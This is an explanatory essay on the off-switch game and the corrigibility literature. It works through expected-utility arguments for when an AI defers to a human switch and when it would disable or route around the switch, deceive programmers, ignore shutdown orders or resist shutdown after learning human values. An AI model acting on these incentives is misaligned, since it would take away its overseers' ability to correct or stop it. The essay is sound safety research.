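# The Off-Switch Game: when an uncertain robot lets itself be switched off

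## How the game is set up and what problem it models

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a human, a robot and a switch that turns the robot off. The robot moves first and can disable the switch, so the human keeps control only if the robot has a reason to leave the switch working. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed in *The Off-Switch Game* that a robot can have such a reason if it works for the human's good but is unsure what that good is. The four researchers, all at the University of California, Berkeley, began from a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". They wanted to know how easy that would be if the machine could act to prevent it.

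### Why a fixed goal is a reason to stay on

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest average.

An agent whose one fixed goal is to fetch coffee scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. If there is a one in ten chance that somebody switches it off on the way, leaving the switch alone gives an expected score of 0.9. Disabling the switch gives a score of 1, minus any penalty for disabling it. The agent therefore disables the switch whenever the penalty is below 0.1, even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

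AI researchers call staying on an instrumental goal, a goal that helps with almost any other goal. Steve Omohundro made the argument well known in 2008, and his *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) condenses it into a chess example. A machine that is off plays no chess, so a machine that exists to play good chess should try to stay on. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), if the owner keeps trying to unplug the chess robot, the robot gains by stopping the owner permanently, because a utility function about chess puts no negative weight on murder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote a shorter version of the argument from a 2016 essay by their co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the slides for his lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell has the coffee robot disable its switch and then Taser everyone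 else in the Starbucks.

The coffee arithmetic shows that an AI can have a reason to resist being switched off even if no one writes self-preservation into it, which some people had denied. The argument applies only to a machine that knows about the switch and can reach it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and has no way to stop them, so its goals make no difference to whether it shuts down.

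### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried the obvious fix of writing the switch into the goal and found it surprisingly hard. They call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and doesn't work to prevent or provoke them. Their small test case, the shutdown problem, is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise does its job well. They also required that any new machine the agent builds obey the button.

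The agent combines two utility functions. One scores ordinary work and may contain mistakes, so the programmers want a shutdown button. The other scores shutting down. The agent uses the first function if nobody presses the button and the second if somebody does.

The problem is the relative size of the agent's rewards for working and for shutting down when the button is pressed. If working earns a reward of 10 and shutting down earns 4, a trick that lowers the chance of a press by 50 percentage points is worth 3 to the agent. It will lie to the programmers or guard the button if doing so uses up less than 3 in reward. If shutting down earns 16 instead, the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed. If it can't reach the button, it may deliberately do something harmful to alarm the programmers into pressing it.

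So the two payments have to balance, and they have to stay in balance as the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues adapted a method by Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, which adds a correction to the shutdown score:

correction = E[work score | no press] − E[shutdown score | press]

E[ ] stands for an expected value, and the correction is calculated separately for each first action the agent might take. With this correction, the expected value is the same whether or not the button is pressed. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up any value just to change the probability of a press.

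That indifference causes two new failures. The agent makes no effort to ensure that machines it builds obey the button. It also acts as if the button will never be pressed, which can lead to odd behavior. In one example from Soares and colleagues, the work score is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the "no press" branch is worth 10. The agent builds the arm because the correction makes the "press" branch worth 10 as well.

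Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result as showing that such a robot is at best indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The words "at best" matter here, given the coin and the arm. In *The Off Switch*, a set of slides for a talk, Hadfield-Menell traces the difficulty to the designer's position. A fixed reward function commits the designer in advance to a view on whether the robot is better on or off, but she is installing a switch because she doesn't yet know which is better.

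Soares and colleagues had considered making the agent uncertain about its utility function but thought little of the idea. They imagined an agent whose task is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and which is unsure only about what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because its uncertainty is about the wrong thing. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, later raised this worry about the Berkeley approach itself.

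### Assistance games

The Berkeley group changed whose goal the robot pursues. In an assistance game, a human and a robot both act and receive the same payoff, which is the human's. That payoff depends on a parameter θ, which is drawn at random and which only the human sees. The robot starts with a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to the various things she might want, and revises them as it watches her act. The same four researchers introduced these games in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's goals from her behaviour.

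In *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, Russell (2019) calls the two players Harriet and Robbie. In a small example, Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55 cents. Robbie knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. Harriet goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

If Harriet were working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10 to her. With Robbie watching, she does better to make one paperclip and one staple, worth only $1.00. In the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player gains by changing alone), Robbie responds by making 50 of each, worth $50.00 to her. If she had made two staples, he would have made 90 staples, worth $49.50, so she gives up ten cents on her own batch to gain fifty cents on his. Robbie learns enough from her choice to pick the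 right batch, but he never learns her exact values.

### The moves, the payoffs and who knows what

The off-switch game is about as small as an assistance game with a switch in it can be. The robot has one action in mind, and U stands for the value of that action to the human. It has three moves:

- **Act:** do it without asking. Disabling the switch belongs here, and so does any other way around the human.
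- **Defer:** propose the action and wait for her answer.
- **Switch off:** shut itself down, which counts as 0.

The human has two replies, and they matter only if the robot defers. She can let it go ahead or switch it off.

| Robot's move | Human switches it off | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

Each entry is the payoff to both players. Setting shutdown at 0 only fixes the scale, so U is positive if the action is better for her than no action and negative if it is worse.

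The human knows U, at least well enough to act on it, but she can't write down her utility function and give it to the robot. The robot knows the rules of the game and has a prior over U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start with the strong assumption that U is actually drawn from that prior, so the robot's initial beliefs are statistically correct. They also note that the switch could be useful even if the robot knew her utility function perfectly, because she might know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't.

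"The Off-Switch Game" compares its setup to the Prisoner's Dilemma, another deliberately simple model of more complicated situations. In the game, the robot can disable its off switch without penalty, there is only one human, and she knows what the robot plans to do.

### Booking a hotel for Harriet

Russell uses a hotel booking to illustrate the game. Robbie is now Harriet's personal assistant and could book her into an expensive hotel, but it doesn't know how she will weigh the comfort against the price. It starts with a uniform prior, treating every net value to her between −40 and +60 as equally likely.

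If Robbie books without asking, the expected value is +10, the midpoint of the range. If it abandons the booking, the value is 0. With only those two options, Robbie would book, with a 40 percent risk of making Harriet worse off.

Now let Robbie explain the plan and wait. Suppose Harriet is rational in the sense the model uses: she allows the booking exactly when U is not negative. There is a 60 percent chance that U lies between 0 and +60, where the average is +30, and she says yes. There is a 40 percent chance that it lies below zero, and she switches Robbie off, for a value of 0. Deferring is therefore worth

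0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

which beats the 10 from booking at once. The difference of 8 is Robbie's incentive to defer, written Δ: the expected value of deferring minus that of the better of the other two moves. One can also get the 8 directly. The bad hotels have an average value of −20 and turn up 40 percent of the time, and Harriet's veto removes exactly that loss.

Russell also mentions the reverse case, a range from −60 to +40. The average is −10, so if Robbie couldn't ask, it would switch itself off and get 0. Deferring is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the incentive to defer is again 8. This time the gain comes from good hotels that Robbie would otherwise have passed up. A robot that shut itself down at every doubt would be of little use, and deferring guards against that timidity as well as against recklessness.

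Deferring to a rational human is never worse than the robot's other moves, whatever the robot's prior, so the result doesn't depend on the numbers in the hotel example. But the advantage of deferring can disappear if the human makes mistakes.

### Why lightning is different

Suppose that a lightning strike, rather than Harriet, might switch Robbie off while it waits, and that the booking still goes ahead 60 percent of the time. Lightning is as likely to stop a good booking as a bad one, so waiting is now worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. That is less than the 10 from booking at once, and a third of what waiting for Harriet was worth.

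In general, let p be the chance that the action goes ahead, and let that chance have nothing to do with U. Then deferring is worth

p × E[U] + (1 − p) × 0

The value of deferring is a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Deferring can tie with the better move in special cases, for instance when p is 1 and acting was best anyway, but it can never beat it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to the indifference that Soares and colleagues had encountered.

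Robbie is as unsure about the hotel in the lightning story as it was before, so uncertainty alone can't give it a reason to defer. A standard result is that an agent that can't learn anything more about its reward behaves as if the average reward were the true one, so Robbie may as well treat the hotel as a sure +10 when it faces lightning. Harriet's choice to press the switch, unlike lightning, depends on U. Her press is therefore evidence that the booking was a bad idea, and the whole case for deferring depends on that evidence.

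### From preprint to textbook

The paper circulated as a preprint in 2016, and the conference version, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), appeared in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Two years later, *Human Compatible* introduced the game to a general audience in a chapter titled "Provably Beneficial AI". Philosophers have also taken up the game. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains it with Russell's hotel example and figures, renaming the characters Alice and Rob, and then questions the assumptions behind the result.

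Russell and Peter Norvig also included the game in the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), the most popular textbook in the field. In Chapter 16, they tell the hotel story and derive the result for that case. In the first chapter, they state the result much more broadly, saying that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective.

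The claim that uncertainty gives a robot an incentive to let itself be switched off is about one particular incentive, in a robot that is playing an assistance game. Some readers complained that it sounds like a theorem about machines in general, and they were right. A designer could give a machine an incentive to shut down without any uncertainty, simply by rewarding it for doing so. Even in an assistance game, uncertainty is not always enough. If Robbie the robot knows that the hotel is worth between +10 and +60 to Harriet, it is uncertain about her preferences but gains nothing by asking, because she would always say yes.

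## Why uncertainty makes the robot defer, and how human error weakens the reason

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved exactly when Robbie gains by asking a rational human, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Suppose Harriet is rational in the model's sense. If Robbie defers, the result is U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. Acting gives U even when U is negative, and switching off gives 0 even when U is positive. So deferring does at least as well as either alternative for every value of U, regardless of Robbie's prior.

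The prior determines how much Robbie gains. Let G be the probability that U is positive times its average value when it is positive. Let L be the probability that U is negative times the average size of the loss when it is negative. Deferring is then worth G, acting is worth G − L, and switching off is worth 0, so

Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L)

In the hotel example, G is 18 and L is 8, so the incentive is again 8. Neither G nor L can be negative, so Δ can't be negative either. Δ is positive exactly when the robot gives some probability to U being above zero and some to U being below zero. This is Theorem 1 of "The Off-Switch Game", and it holds however confident the robot is that its plan is good.

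### Doubt about the sign

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that more uncertainty gives the robot a stronger incentive to keep its off switch. That is true of the normal priors in their plots, but not in general. If the prior is uniform between 10 and 90, the robot is very unsure of U, but no possible value is negative, so L is 0 and Δ is 0. If the prior is uniform between −1 and 3, a range one-twentieth as wide, there is a one in four chance of a loss, and the average loss is 0.5, so Δ is 0.125. The incentive depends on doubt about whether the action is better than doing nothing. A normal prior always has a tail on each side of zero, so widening it always adds to this doubt.

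### The value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information, which is how much one can expect a decision to improve from learning something before making it. The theorem is that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

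Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reduces the proof to the order of two operations. Write g(k, j) for the utility of act j when the evidence comes out as k, multiplied by the probability of k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each possible result and adds up the values, while on the right it must pick one act for all the results. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could still pick the same act every time, and it is larger if no single act is best for every result.

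Booking contributes 18 to the expected value from cases where Harriet would say yes and −8 from cases where she would say no. Switching off contributes 0 in either case. If Robbie waits for her answer, it can book after a yes and switch off after a no, which gives 18 + 0 = 18. If it chooses before she answers, it gets at most 18 − 8 = 10, by booking.

The proof assumes that looking at the evidence has no harmful side effects. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Neth mentions a similar worry that Robbie's proposal might change what Harriet wants.

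### A robot that already knows U

If the robot is certain of U, it has nothing to learn from asking. Write π for the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. Then

Δ = −U(1 − π) if U ≥ 0, and Δ = Uπ if U < 0

(The preprint has these two cases the wrong way round.) Both expressions are zero if Harriet is sure to make the right choice and negative if she might not. If Robbie knows that a hotel is worth 10 and Harriet turns down one such hotel in twenty, deferring is worth 9.5, so Robbie books without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot that is certain of the value of its action defers only to a rational human, though strictly she needs to be right only about the case at hand. Even then the robot is indifferent, so a slight disadvantage to asking would make it act.

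Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, found the same pattern in robots that learn a human's utility from data. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons from a simulated human. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. They also proved that a robot will defer to an error-prone human only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, though, because the harm from her errors may outweigh the benefit of her answers.

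### A human who makes mistakes

To model mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational human, who errs less often the more is at stake. She lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 1, she chooses wrongly 27 percent of the time when 1 unit is at stake, 5 percent of the time when 3 units are, and less than 1 percent of the time when 5 are. As β shrinks towards zero she becomes rational, and as it grows her choice approaches a coin toss.

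Suppose also that the robot's prior is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Deferring is worth E[Uπ(U)], and a standard identity for normal distributions splits this into μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. Subtracting the better of μ (for acting) and 0 (for switching off) gives Theorem 2:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

- **σ²** is the variance of the prior, a measure of how unsure the robot is.
- **π′** is the slope of π, or how fast her chance of saying yes rises as the action gets better. E[π′] is its average over the prior.
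- **|μ|** is the size of the prior mean, ignoring its sign.
- **Pr(C)** is the probability that she corrects the robot, meaning that she overrules its best guess. If μ is positive, she does so by switching the robot off. If μ is negative, she does so by letting the action go ahead.

The robot would expect to lose |μ|Pr(C) if her corrections were random. Because they aren't random, it also gains σ²E[π′]. If she were no more likely to approve good actions than bad ones, E[π′] would be zero and the robot would have nothing to gain from asking her.

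The formula also covers a rational human. Her π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so E[π′] is the prior density at zero. The table gives values for μ = 1, where the robot favours acting.

| Human | σ | σ²E[π′] | Pr(C) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| Rational | 1 | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.083 |
| Rational | 3 | 1.132 | 0.369 | 0.763 |
| Noisily rational, β = 1 | 1 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 |
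| Noisily rational, β = 1 | 3 | 0.991 | 0.387 | 0.604 |

With a rational human, the robot's incentive to defer shrinks almost to zero as the robot becomes more certain, but it never becomes negative. With the error-prone human, a robot with σ = 1 does better to act without asking. A robot with σ = 3 defers to the same person, partly because it has more to learn and partly because larger values of U, which she rarely gets wrong, are more likely. If μ is 0, the loss term disappears and the robot gains by deferring to anyone who does better than chance.

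Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, so σ is small, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so β is large. They say giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Most people would agree, but the same formula applies to an adult whenever the robot is confident enough and rates her judgement low enough.

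### Why designers can't just add uncertainty

Since uncertainty makes the robot defer, a designer could try to make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea by modeling a designer who builds robots for customers she hasn't met. She knows how tastes vary across her customers, and each robot gets a noisy hint about its own customer's tastes. She can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to trust the hint less than it should.

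The robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. As their uncertainty rose above that level, their incentive to defer kept growing but their value to the customer fell, and it fell faster when they had more actions to choose from. A robot that has no idea what its customer likes can still ask permission, but it can't work out what to propose. The researchers infer that incentives for human oversight will be harder to create as an AI's decisions become more complex.

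### How accurate the human has to be

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) tries to avoid assuming normal priors and smooth error curves, which are convenient but unrealistic. It models a human who errs as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes the opposite of her real one. This is harmless here because, with only two options, a wrong choice is always the worst choice, though Benavoli and colleagues find it counterintuitive to model people as minimising their own utility.

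The preprint misprints two of its formulas, but redoing the algebra gives a simple rule. Deferring beats acting when

P(bad) × average harm × P(veto if bad) > P(good) × average benefit × P(veto if good)

Robbie should defer rather than book if the harm that Harriet's correct vetoes prevent exceeds the good that her mistaken vetoes lose. Suppose she is right with probability q, whether the hotel is good or bad. Then deferring is better than booking if 8q is greater than 18(1 − q), so she must be right more than about 69 percent of the time. Deferring is better than switching off if she is right more than about 31 percent of the time.

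The kind of mistake also matters, because if a robot leans towards acting, only wrong rejections can make deferring worse than acting. Wrong approvals don't appear in the rule, since Robbie would have booked those hotels anyway. If Harriet approves everything, deferring and booking give the same result. If she rejects every bad hotel, she can also reject up to 44 percent of the good ones before Robbie does better by not asking.

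Wängberg and colleagues say that five numbers determine the robot's choice: the probability that U is positive, the average values of U when it is positive and when it is negative, and the human's accuracy in each case. This is right only if her accuracy doesn't depend on how much is at stake. A noisily rational human's accuracy does depend on the stakes, so one has to add up the harm and the lost benefit from her errors over the individual values of U.

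### When obedience costs the human something

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a human and can disobey any of them. The robot infers from the orders what she wants, then does whatever it expects to be best for her. They proved that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. If she makes mistakes, a robot that always obeys is limited by her judgement, but one that sometimes disobeys can do better for her.

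In simulations, the robot chose among ten actions and learned how much the human cared about ten features of them. As it learned, it produced more value for her than an obedient robot would. It also obeyed her less and less, until it followed her orders only when they called for the best action. The robot's eventual advantage was larger with a more error-prone human, but it took longer to appear because her orders revealed less about what she wanted.

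This all assumes that the robot has an accurate model of the human. When Milli and colleagues left features the human cared about out of the model, the robot disobeyed too often and could serve her worse than a blindly obedient robot would. When they added irrelevant features, it became more obedient but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. They also favour a simple learning method that finds the preferences that best explain her orders and ignores the prior. A robot using this method obeys her first order whenever any other robot that infers her preferences from her orders would. They advise aiming in the long run for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, and erring towards obedience in the meantime.

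### Robots that don't want to know

Neth also challenges the link between uncertainty and deference by questioning whether a robot will value information. Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility, and people may want robots that don't. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, for example, an agent can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such an agent sometimes refuses free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem also fails for agents whose beliefs are too vague to express as exact probabilities.

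The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a mindworm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he has no reason to want the experiment. Neth argues that an advanced robot should have milder doubts of the same kind, since exact updating can take an impractical amount of computation and physical machines malfunction. Any such doubt, however small, makes it rational to decline information in some situation. Neth also disputes the suggestion that designers should avoid building robots with unusual attitudes to risk, since many people dislike risk and would want their assistants to take that into account.

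These points weaken the case for deferring less in the original game than in the general theorem. If the human is rational, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives for every value of U, so even a robot that cares only about the worst case loses nothing by deferring. If the human's answer takes effect automatically, it also doesn't matter how the robot revises its beliefs. In a footnote, Neth links the objection to a version of the game in which the robot decides again after hearing the answer.

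### When one mistake in eighty is too many

Neth's objection about misleading answers is more serious. Suppose Robbie's prior for the hotel is uniform between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40. Deferring to a rational human is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Δ is only 0.5. Now suppose that her answer is wrong with probability ε, because Robbie mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Deferring is then worth

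40.5(1 − ε) − 0.5ε = 40.5 − 41ε

which falls below 40 once ε is above about 1.2 percent. From then on Robbie books without asking.

If ε is 2 percent, Robbie would book even after hearing a no. By Bayes' theorem, a no then means an 84 percent chance that she really doesn't want the hotel. But the bad hotels are worth −5 to her on average and the good ones 45, so Robbie still expects booking to be worth about 2.8. Robbie can therefore listen to her without losing anything, but letting her decide would lower the expected payoff. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) cites the general principle: under standard conditions, an agent willingly leaves a decision to an expert if and only if it would adopt the expert's beliefs on learning them.

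Neth's 1.2 percent limit assumes that Harriet is as likely to be wrong about a hotel worth 90 as about one worth 1, which describes a bad phone line better than a person. Under the same prior, a noisily rational Harriet with β = 2 would give the wrong answer about 2.8 percent of the time, more than twice Neth's limit. Yet Δ would still be about 0.44, because nearly all her mistakes would be about hotels worth close to zero. Neth is still right that for any fixed error rate above zero, there is a prior confident enough to make the robot act without asking.

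One could reply that the robot is then right not to defer. If it has good reason to think the plan is excellent and her answer unreliable, asking her would be bad for her by her own standards, much as Milli and colleagues argue. Neth accepts this for a robot with a reasonable prior. But a robot with a strange prior would reason the same way, and its decision might be irreversible, as in Russell's example of a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

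The off-switch game was attractive because the robot would defer to people even if designers hadn't specified human values correctly. If the human is rational, the robot defers whatever its prior over her preferences. Once she can make mistakes, whether it defers depends on that prior, and Neth expects a correct prior to be as hard to specify as a correct reward function.

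## When the robot's model of human values is wrong, or has nothing left to learn

A robot's prior can be wrong in a way that no answer from the human will correct. Carey built a series of small games around such a case. In each game the robot's code may contain a mistake, and Carey asks whether the human can give any instructions that make using the robot better for her, on average, than not using it.

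### A minus sign in the wrong place

Suppose Robbie can carry out a safe plan, worth 1 to Harriet, or a risky plan, worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. Only Harriet knows the value of θ. She tells Robbie which plan to follow, and Robbie works out what her order implies about θ.

The programmers have a 90 percent chance of having written the formula correctly and a 10 percent chance of having got the sign wrong. If the sign is wrong, Robbie values the risky plan at 2 + 52θ. This faulty Robbie is still uncertain about θ and learns from Harriet's orders, but it values the risky plan at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it follows the risky plan whatever she says.

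The error matters only if θ is 1, which is true half the time, so there is a 5 percent chance of losing 50. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. In the other 95 percent of cases Harriet gets at most 2, which adds at most 1.9. The expected value is therefore negative whatever she does, and it is −1.05 with the best possible orders. The result depends on the numbers Carey chose. If the chance of a sign error were below about 6 percent, Harriet's expected payoff would be positive, though she still couldn't stop a faulty Robbie.

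Adding an off switch doesn't help if Robbie decides for itself whether to obey. Carey lets Harriet order a shutdown, worth 0, after Robbie has started on the risky plan but before the plan does any harm. A faulty Robbie compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on. In the off-switch game's terms, it gives zero probability to U being negative, so L is 0 and it gains nothing by deferring. Theorem 1 describes this robot's incentives correctly, but Robbie's beliefs are false, and Robbie can't learn of the error from Harriet's orders because it doesn't consider that a sign could be wrong.

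Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume an accurate prior in their proofs and leave misspecification, meaning errors in the robot's built-in model that it can't detect, to future work. On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said he would let a robot judge when to defer only if its designers have done a good job of identifying what matters to people, as they perhaps can for a self-driving car.

### Patching the switch

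The obvious fix is to hard-code Robbie to shut down on command. Harriet can then order the safe plan every time, and order a shutdown if Robbie starts on the risky one. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an expected value of 0.9. Approving the risky plan when θ is 0 raises that to 1.45. This is 2.5 more than the −1.05 she could get before, because the switch now prevents the one disastrous case.

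This works only if Robbie can't get around the switch. Carey next adds a detour that leads to the risky plan without passing the point where Harriet can order a shutdown. Robbie assumes that Harriet occasionally gives a wrong order, so a faulty Robbie sees a small chance that she will stop a plan it considers excellent. It therefore takes the detour, so there is again a 5 percent chance of losing 50.

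Designers might try rewarding Robbie for shutting down. If the reward is 100, more than any plan offers, Robbie will shut down whether he is faulty or working, and the game will be worth nothing to Harriet.

A subtler patch is utility indifference, the balancing method that Soares and colleagues had adapted from Armstrong. In Carey's simple version, once Robbie has reached the switch, it gets as much from shutting down as it expects to gain by carrying on. If a faulty Robbie would lose 0.01 by taking the detour, it goes to the switch and Harriet can stop it. If it would gain 0.01, perhaps because it can put the switch's parts to some other use, it takes the detour and Harriet may lose 50. Carey calls this brittle because a designer can't count on Robbie always losing something by taking the detour. The detour could also stand for Robbie removing its own shutdown mechanism.

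The designers could instead keep Robbie exactly indifferent between the switch and the detour, but then its preferences wouldn't determine which one it takes. They could tell it to follow Harriet's orders whenever it is indifferent, but Carey notes that it would then have to follow her orders whenever shutdown was possible, and she would have little reason to give it any autonomy.

### A switch that doesn't depend on the rest

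The sign error is only an example. Carey says a wrong prior would cause the same problems, and a mistake in how the robot weighs the future against the present would cause similar ones. To be safe from all such errors, a robot would have to be "uncertain about all things that could possibly matter". Reasoning exactly over every possible world and every possible set of values takes far too much computation, so engineers will use approximations, which may contain mistakes of their own.

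A robot's checks on its own model can fail in the same way. Milli and colleagues proposed a trial period in which the robot obeys, after which it uses its own judgement only if its model predicted the human's orders well. Carey imagines a robot whose model treats two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The human always orders the good one, so the robot's predictions look perfect, but once the trial ends the robot picks the bad one every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

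Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module with code that engineers can verify, and that the module should still work if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The module must be able to override the robot. The robot must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, and should have a slight incentive to keep it. Verifying a small override looks achievable, but the incentives are harder to secure because they come from the rest of the system, which might be wrong. Carey thinks an assistance game could describe a robot that meets these conditions, but doesn't give a design.

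### Learn first, then ignore the switch

Even a robot without bugs may lose its reason to defer. In the off-switch game, the human's answer is the robot's only source of information about U, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. A robot with other sources might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

The hotel example shows how this could happen. Suppose Harriet gives the right answer 95 percent of the time. Deferring is then worth

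0.95 × 18 − 0.05 × 8 = 16.7

Now suppose Robbie can disable the switch and read her old emails until it knows exactly what she wants. It will then book all the good hotels and none of the bad ones, which is worth 18. Robbie gains 1.3 by disabling the switch.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes the argument in general form. The article comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. It describes an AI that considers three goals equally likely to be the right one, where no single outcome scores well on all three. The AI also believes that people know the right goal, in the sense that whatever they work towards tends to score well on it. When the AI starts to pursue one goal and sees its programmers heading for the switch, it concludes that this goal was wrong and that the other two are now equally likely.

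For example, suppose the AI would score 100 by pursuing the right goal, 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and 50 by dividing its effort between them. People would score 60 without its help. The AI then does best by letting people switch it off, even though they are much less capable, because they know what to aim for. With more possible goals, the AI would defer to even less capable people. If ten goals were equally likely, dividing its effort evenly would score only 10, so the AI would defer to people who could score 11.

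But the AI can also refuse to shut down, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. If studying people reduces the payoff by 1, this plan is worth 99, compared with the 60 the AI expects from shutting down. An AI that can predict this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

Designers could try to block this option by making the right goal impossible to learn, but that would also remove the AI's reason to defer. The AI defers only if what people do depends on which goal is right, and when that is true, it can learn from watching them. An AI with doubts it can never resolve acts on the average of the remaining goals, as Robbie does when facing the lightning.

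Let T be the goal the AI would settle on after learning everything it can. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI will resist shutdown as much as if its designers had given it T from the start. It will also resist changes to its learning rule, since a different rule would lead it away from T.

Arbital's discussion favors an AI that would treat an attempted shutdown as evidence that its own conclusions will be wrong however carefully it reasons. It points to a similar structure in Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that whichever of two cities he chooses will be the one where he dies. It suggests studying the puzzle further but leaves open whether any solution would help with shutdown.

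### When refusing to shut down is good for people

A robot that refuses to shut down may still be acting in people's interests. In the example with three goals, staying on is worth 99 and shutting down is worth 60. If the right goal is what people really want, they are better off when the robot stays on. Hadfield-Menell accepted this on AXRP, saying that nobody needs an off switch if the designers set up the robot's learning correctly and it has truly resolved its uncertainty. He added that people's preferences may drift, in which case the robot would always have more to learn.

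A well-designed assistant would also have good reason not to stop learning too early. If it expects to work for a million days, spending one more day finding out what people want uses about a millionth of its time. That day is worthwhile if it has more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of everything that follows.

This defence assumes that the right goal is among those the robot considers. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute between MIRI and Russell's group at Berkeley, gives an example where it isn't. An AI is certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but it doesn't know the colour. People try to shut it down, arguing that it might get the colour wrong. The AI asks what their favourite colour is, they say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

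Russell replied that the AI in this story is completely certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except paperclips. If the prior excluded people's true values but included something 0.1 percent different, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve alone. He also pointed out that "keep observing" is itself an action. The robot would ask permission to keep observing unless doing so was guaranteed to be harmless, in which case he saw no problem.

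Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks every learning rule anyone knows how to write down would give the AI a goal far from human values, and that pursuing this goal would destroy everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce an AI that does what people want, but that AI still wouldn't let them switch it off. Astral Codex Ten identifies the central question as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

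Russell's 0.1 percent is a difference in how much people benefit, so it is small by definition. A small difference in the specification can do much more damage. In Carey's game, one wrong sign makes the robot value a loss of 50 as a gain of 54. Russell's point about asking permission also assumes that the human judges well. In the hotel example, Robbie knows that reading the emails will help and that Harriet sometimes refuses good proposals, so it does better not to ask.

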